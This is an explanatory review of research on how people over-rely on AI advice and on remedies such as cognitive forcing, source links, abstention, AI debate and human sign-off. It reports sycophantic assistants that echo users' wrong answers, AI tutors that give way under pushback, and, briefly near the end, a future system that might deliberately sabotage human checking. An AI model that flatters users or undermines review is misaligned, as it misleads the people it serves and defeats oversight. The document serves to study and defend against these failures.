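In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested whether training protects people from agreeable chatbots. Sixty people with little chatbot experience ranked items by their value for survival in four imagined emergencies. For each emergency, they ranked the items alone, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. After two emergencies, everyone watched a video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. Then 32 participants learned ways to counter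 it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of prompts and asking for criticism and evidence. The other 28 learned general prompting tips.

The assistant gave worse advice to people whose first rankings were worse, though they needed help the most. For every four additional wrong items in a person's first ranking, the assistant's ranking had about one more.

The training against sycophancy changed this only slightly. The trained group's assistant became much less likely than the other group's to give a wrong item the same rank the user had given it. But it did not repeat detectably fewer of the user's wrong items, and final rankings did not measurably improve. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. It also can't show what the initial warning about sycophancy achieved, because both groups received it.

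Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that some of the repetition comes from language models' tendency to reuse what is already in the conversation, rather than from a tendency to please the user. A wrong item may then reappear just because the user mentioned it. If so, asking for criticism after sharing a ranking comes too late, and it may work better to get the assistant's ranking before revealing one's own.

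General warnings do even less. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Another measure made people more skeptical of AI in general but no less influenced by specific false claims. Telling people where a system tends to fail was more promising and helped them check for errors in three kinds of task. A novice can use such information without knowing the subject, for example by looking up dates if the assistant often gets them wrong.

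A 20-hour course was not enough to protect the AI-trained physicians described earlier. A June 2026 trial tested a more specific measure, in which some of its 72 physicians saw cues about accuracy and confidence alongside advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In principle, people can use an assistant's overall accuracy only to judge how much to trust it in general, while its confidence in a particular answer can help them tell right answers from wrong ones, provided it is less confident when it is wrong.

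### Thinking before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing interrupts people as they make a decision so that they think instead of accepting a suggestion out of habit. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some had to choose before they saw an AI's suggestion and could then revise their choice. Some waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they asked. Two comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

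The forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with immediate explanations, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, so they may do less for some of the users who most need protection.

Less over-reliance on AI doesn't prove that people are better at telling its correct advice from its incorrect advice, and later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing may have made automation bias worse.

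Committing to an answer first probably suits experts better than novices, whose first answer may be little more than a guess. The first answer gives the most protection if the assistant never sees it, because sharing it can backfire. Koyuturk's participants all made a ranking before the chat, and their mistakes still ended up in the assistant's advice.

### Evidence instead of verdicts

Designers often add explanations, hoping people will notice faulty reasoning. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with a total of 731 people found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. For example, a route drawn through a maze is easy to check, but checking a page of legal reasoning may take longer than answering the question. Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations can make people rely more on both right and wrong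 answers, whereas links to sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong ones.

The clearest comparison comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study that asked people to judge whether sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of this work. The figures below cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right 60.5% of the time.

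| What people saw | Accuracy, AI-right cases | Accuracy, AI-wrong cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two opposing sets of reasoning and verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Search results and quotations helped people when the AI was right and did not harm them when it was wrong. People became better at separating accurate sentences from inaccurate ones (*d′* rose from 0.85 to 1.18), and how readily they sided with the AI changed little (*c* moved from −0.14 to −0.23). Both signal detection measures are calculated from these averages.

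Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people follow it more, whether it was right or wrong. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also led to over-reliance, even though the scores were fairly well calibrated. Good calibration apparently doesn't prevent this when people see the score next to an answer they can accept.

Jain and colleagues point out that some of the quotations may have been sound even when the AI's verdict was wrong. The benefit might be smaller if an assistant chose only sources that supported its mistake, as a sycophantic one could.

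### Assistants that stay silent or hold firm

An assistant can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, choosing before they saw the AI's response. For one group, the AI gave no advice on two decisions. This group had read that the AI would advise only when its input would be useful, but the researchers chose those two decisions at random. The researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

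| | AI that always advised | AI that sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skill highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect differed significantly between self-rated experts and less confident people, although the small drop among the less confident could be due to chance. Abstention seems to have prevented a decline among the self-rated experts. When their first answer was wrong, those with the constant adviser accepted its advice 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while those with the abstaining adviser accepted it 61% of the time early on and 67% later.

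The researchers attribute this to not having to weigh every recommendation. Self-rated experts with the abstaining AI reported about 20% less mental burden, but the researchers estimate that this reduction explains only about 2 of the 15 points.

The AI's advice was always correct, so the experiment shows that abstention can reduce experts' under-reliance, but not that it helps anyone resist wrong advice. In real use, an assistant would be designed to stay silent when it was likely to be wrong, and would sometimes withhold correct advice. The invented novice from the measurement section is right 50% of the time alone, 90% with correct advice and 15% with wrong advice. Silence raises this novice's overall accuracy only if more than 53% of the withheld advice would have been wrong. For the invented expert, who needs the advice less, the threshold is 33%. An assistant that abstains too readily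 could therefore help experts and harm novices.

Making the assistant less agreeable is a more direct remedy for sycophancy, and a corrective chatbot helped the machine-learning students described earlier. According to the Technical University of Munich article *Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage* (2026), Enkelejda and Gjergji Kasneci tested whether AI tutors keep correcting students who push back. Simulated students stated a misconception, were corrected and then applied pressure, for instance by citing a teacher or asking the tutor not to make them feel wrong. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since surpassed by newer models, gave way in about 14% of 4,529 replies.

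The student was always wrong in this test, so a tutor that rejected every objection would get a perfect score, even though it would also reject valid objections. A better test would include some valid objections, because the tutor needs to tell correct claims from mistaken ones as much as its users do.

### Debate between AI systems

Novices benefit from sources only if they can understand them. Debate is a proposed way to check answers that lie beyond the judge's knowledge. Two AI systems, usually copies of the same model, argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. Since each system tries to win, it looks for flaws in the other's case, and the person has to judge only the points in dispute. If one system argues that a small trial proves a drug useless, the other can reply that a trial with so few patients could easily miss a real effect. A student who would never have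 thought of this objection may still be able to follow it.

The method depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. An AI critic is a simpler version that points out flaws in an answer without defending an alternative.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported an early success with debate. People answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read. The debaters, running on GPT-4 Turbo, could read and quote the full text, and software marked which quotations were genuine. People chose the right answer 88% of the time with a debate, 78% with a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 60% without help.

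In tests with AI judges, making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, while making a single adviser more persuasive lowered it. But the human judges lacked only access to the text and could have understood it if they had read it. The verified quotations also mattered, because without them a debater could have made up a different story.

Two later studies used claims about the real world. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to judge claims about it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used claims about little-known developments in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. They ran five experiments with 507 participants in total.

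| Study | Accuracy before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The results of Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate helped people tell their right answers from their wrong ones, at least if they held mainstream views. Calculations from the study's averages show that these people corrected about 43% of their wrong answers after a debate and 42% after hearing a single adviser. But they abandoned 13% of their right answers after a debate, compared with 36% after hearing the adviser. For people with skeptical views, the advantage of debate was smaller and not statistically significant.

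The same experiment shows that an adviser's agreement can keep people from correcting their errors. Across both groups, 81% of people who already held a wrong answer kept it when the single adviser argued for it, compared with 25% when the adviser argued against it.

The improvement Carro and colleagues found is less impressive than it looks. People in the debate group started 10 points behind those with the single adviser, so part of their gain may just be a return to normal after an unlucky start. They also finished at only 57.6% accuracy on two-choice questions, where guessing would give 50%. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, but having people discuss the debate with one another did not help.

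Other tests found no overall benefit. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and told them that the AI assistant was usually right. Half read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before chatting with the assistant. They did better than the others on questions the assistant got wrong. But they also moved less towards its answers in general, and the study found no significant evidence that they were better at telling which answers to follow. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other half and 75% for the assistant alone.

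In the fact-checking experiment, seeing two opposing cases neither helped nor harmed people, who may have ignored both cases. Jain and colleagues also describe an AI critic, CriticGPT, that outperformed individual people at the task, but people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Research summarised by Carro and colleagues suggests that debate helps mainly when the debaters know more than the judge. If so, novices should gain more from debate than experts, which would narrow the gap. But none of these experiments tested this by having experts and novices judge the same debates.

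### Different defaults for novices and experts

If the same design affects experts and novices differently, each group could have its own settings. The abstention study recommends giving confident, experienced users an assistant that sometimes stays silent, and giving people who depend on guidance one that always advises. It suggests using a short questionnaire to decide which assistant each person gets.

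The fact-checking experiments also support adapting help to skill. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people after they had gained practice, accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer changed accuracy significantly, and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores now lowered accuracy on the sentences where the AI was unsure. Help that suits beginners can hinder similar people once they have practice, although other things may have changed between the experiments.

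A reasonable default would give novices answers based on material that a competent person has already checked, with sources they can open. Experts could see the sources first and the verdict only if they ask for it.

The main objection is that people are poor judges of their own expertise. In the abstention study, self-rated skill predicted how people responded when the AI abstained, but actual accuracy did not. A questionnaire might therefore identify who will tire of advice but not who can spot a mistake in it. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who rated themselves highly were also no better at resisting a persuasive AI.

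Sorting users by whether they call themselves experts would misplace many people, even if their answers were fairly honest. Suppose an assistant has 300 expert users and 700 novices, and 80% of the experts and 20% of the novices call themselves experts. The expert setting then has 240 experts and 140 novices, so more than a third of its users are novices. Novices may also claim expertise to avoid the designs that make them think hardest, since people dislike those designs.

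A fixed setting also wouldn't suit people who are experts at one task and novices at the next. It would make more sense to set the default for each task, perhaps after a few short questions with known answers.

An assistant may challenge users less when they sound knowledgeable, so a user's stated expertise should change only how much information the assistant shows and in what order. It shouldn't change the answer or whether the assistant points out a mistake.

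### Who should sign off

Courts have mostly held people and organisations responsible for the AI output they use. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Courts in several countries have also punished lawyers for submitting citations that an AI had invented, treating this as a failure to verify them.

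This favours giving final sign-off to someone who could find the error, even if that person isn't the most senior. Whoever signs off also needs the original material, because an AI's summary can't show what it left out.

Novices can do some of the checking. In a legal brief, for example, a trainee can confirm that each cited case exists and that the quotations match, while a specialist judges whether the cases support the argument. This lets novices catch the errors that take only diligence to find and leaves the specialist more time for the rest. A signature that records who checked what is also more informative than a single approval of the whole document.

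Human review can add nothing, or even lower accuracy, when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer. On all 1,918 sentences in the fact-checking study, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority verdict of several people working without help was right 80.6% of the time. People did better only on the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence. On the rest, the published figures imply that the AI was right about 92% of the time and people about 82%. Sending only the 280 uncertain sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving those people search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%.

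That approach requires knowing when the AI's confidence is reliable, which researchers can establish only where someone has the right answers. Review is pointless if the reviewer approves everything or if a machine has already settled the question, as a proof checker does for a proof's validity.

Jain and colleagues still want people involved as AI improves. An AI may have weaknesses that people don't share, it may fail to reflect human values in new situations, and a future system might deliberately sabotage the checking. These are good reasons for some independent human review, but not for having a person approve every answer. Careful review of a random sample could reveal more than a hurried look at everything.

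An organisation can test whether its reviewers add anything by planting known errors among sound work, then counting the errors they catch and the sound work they reject.
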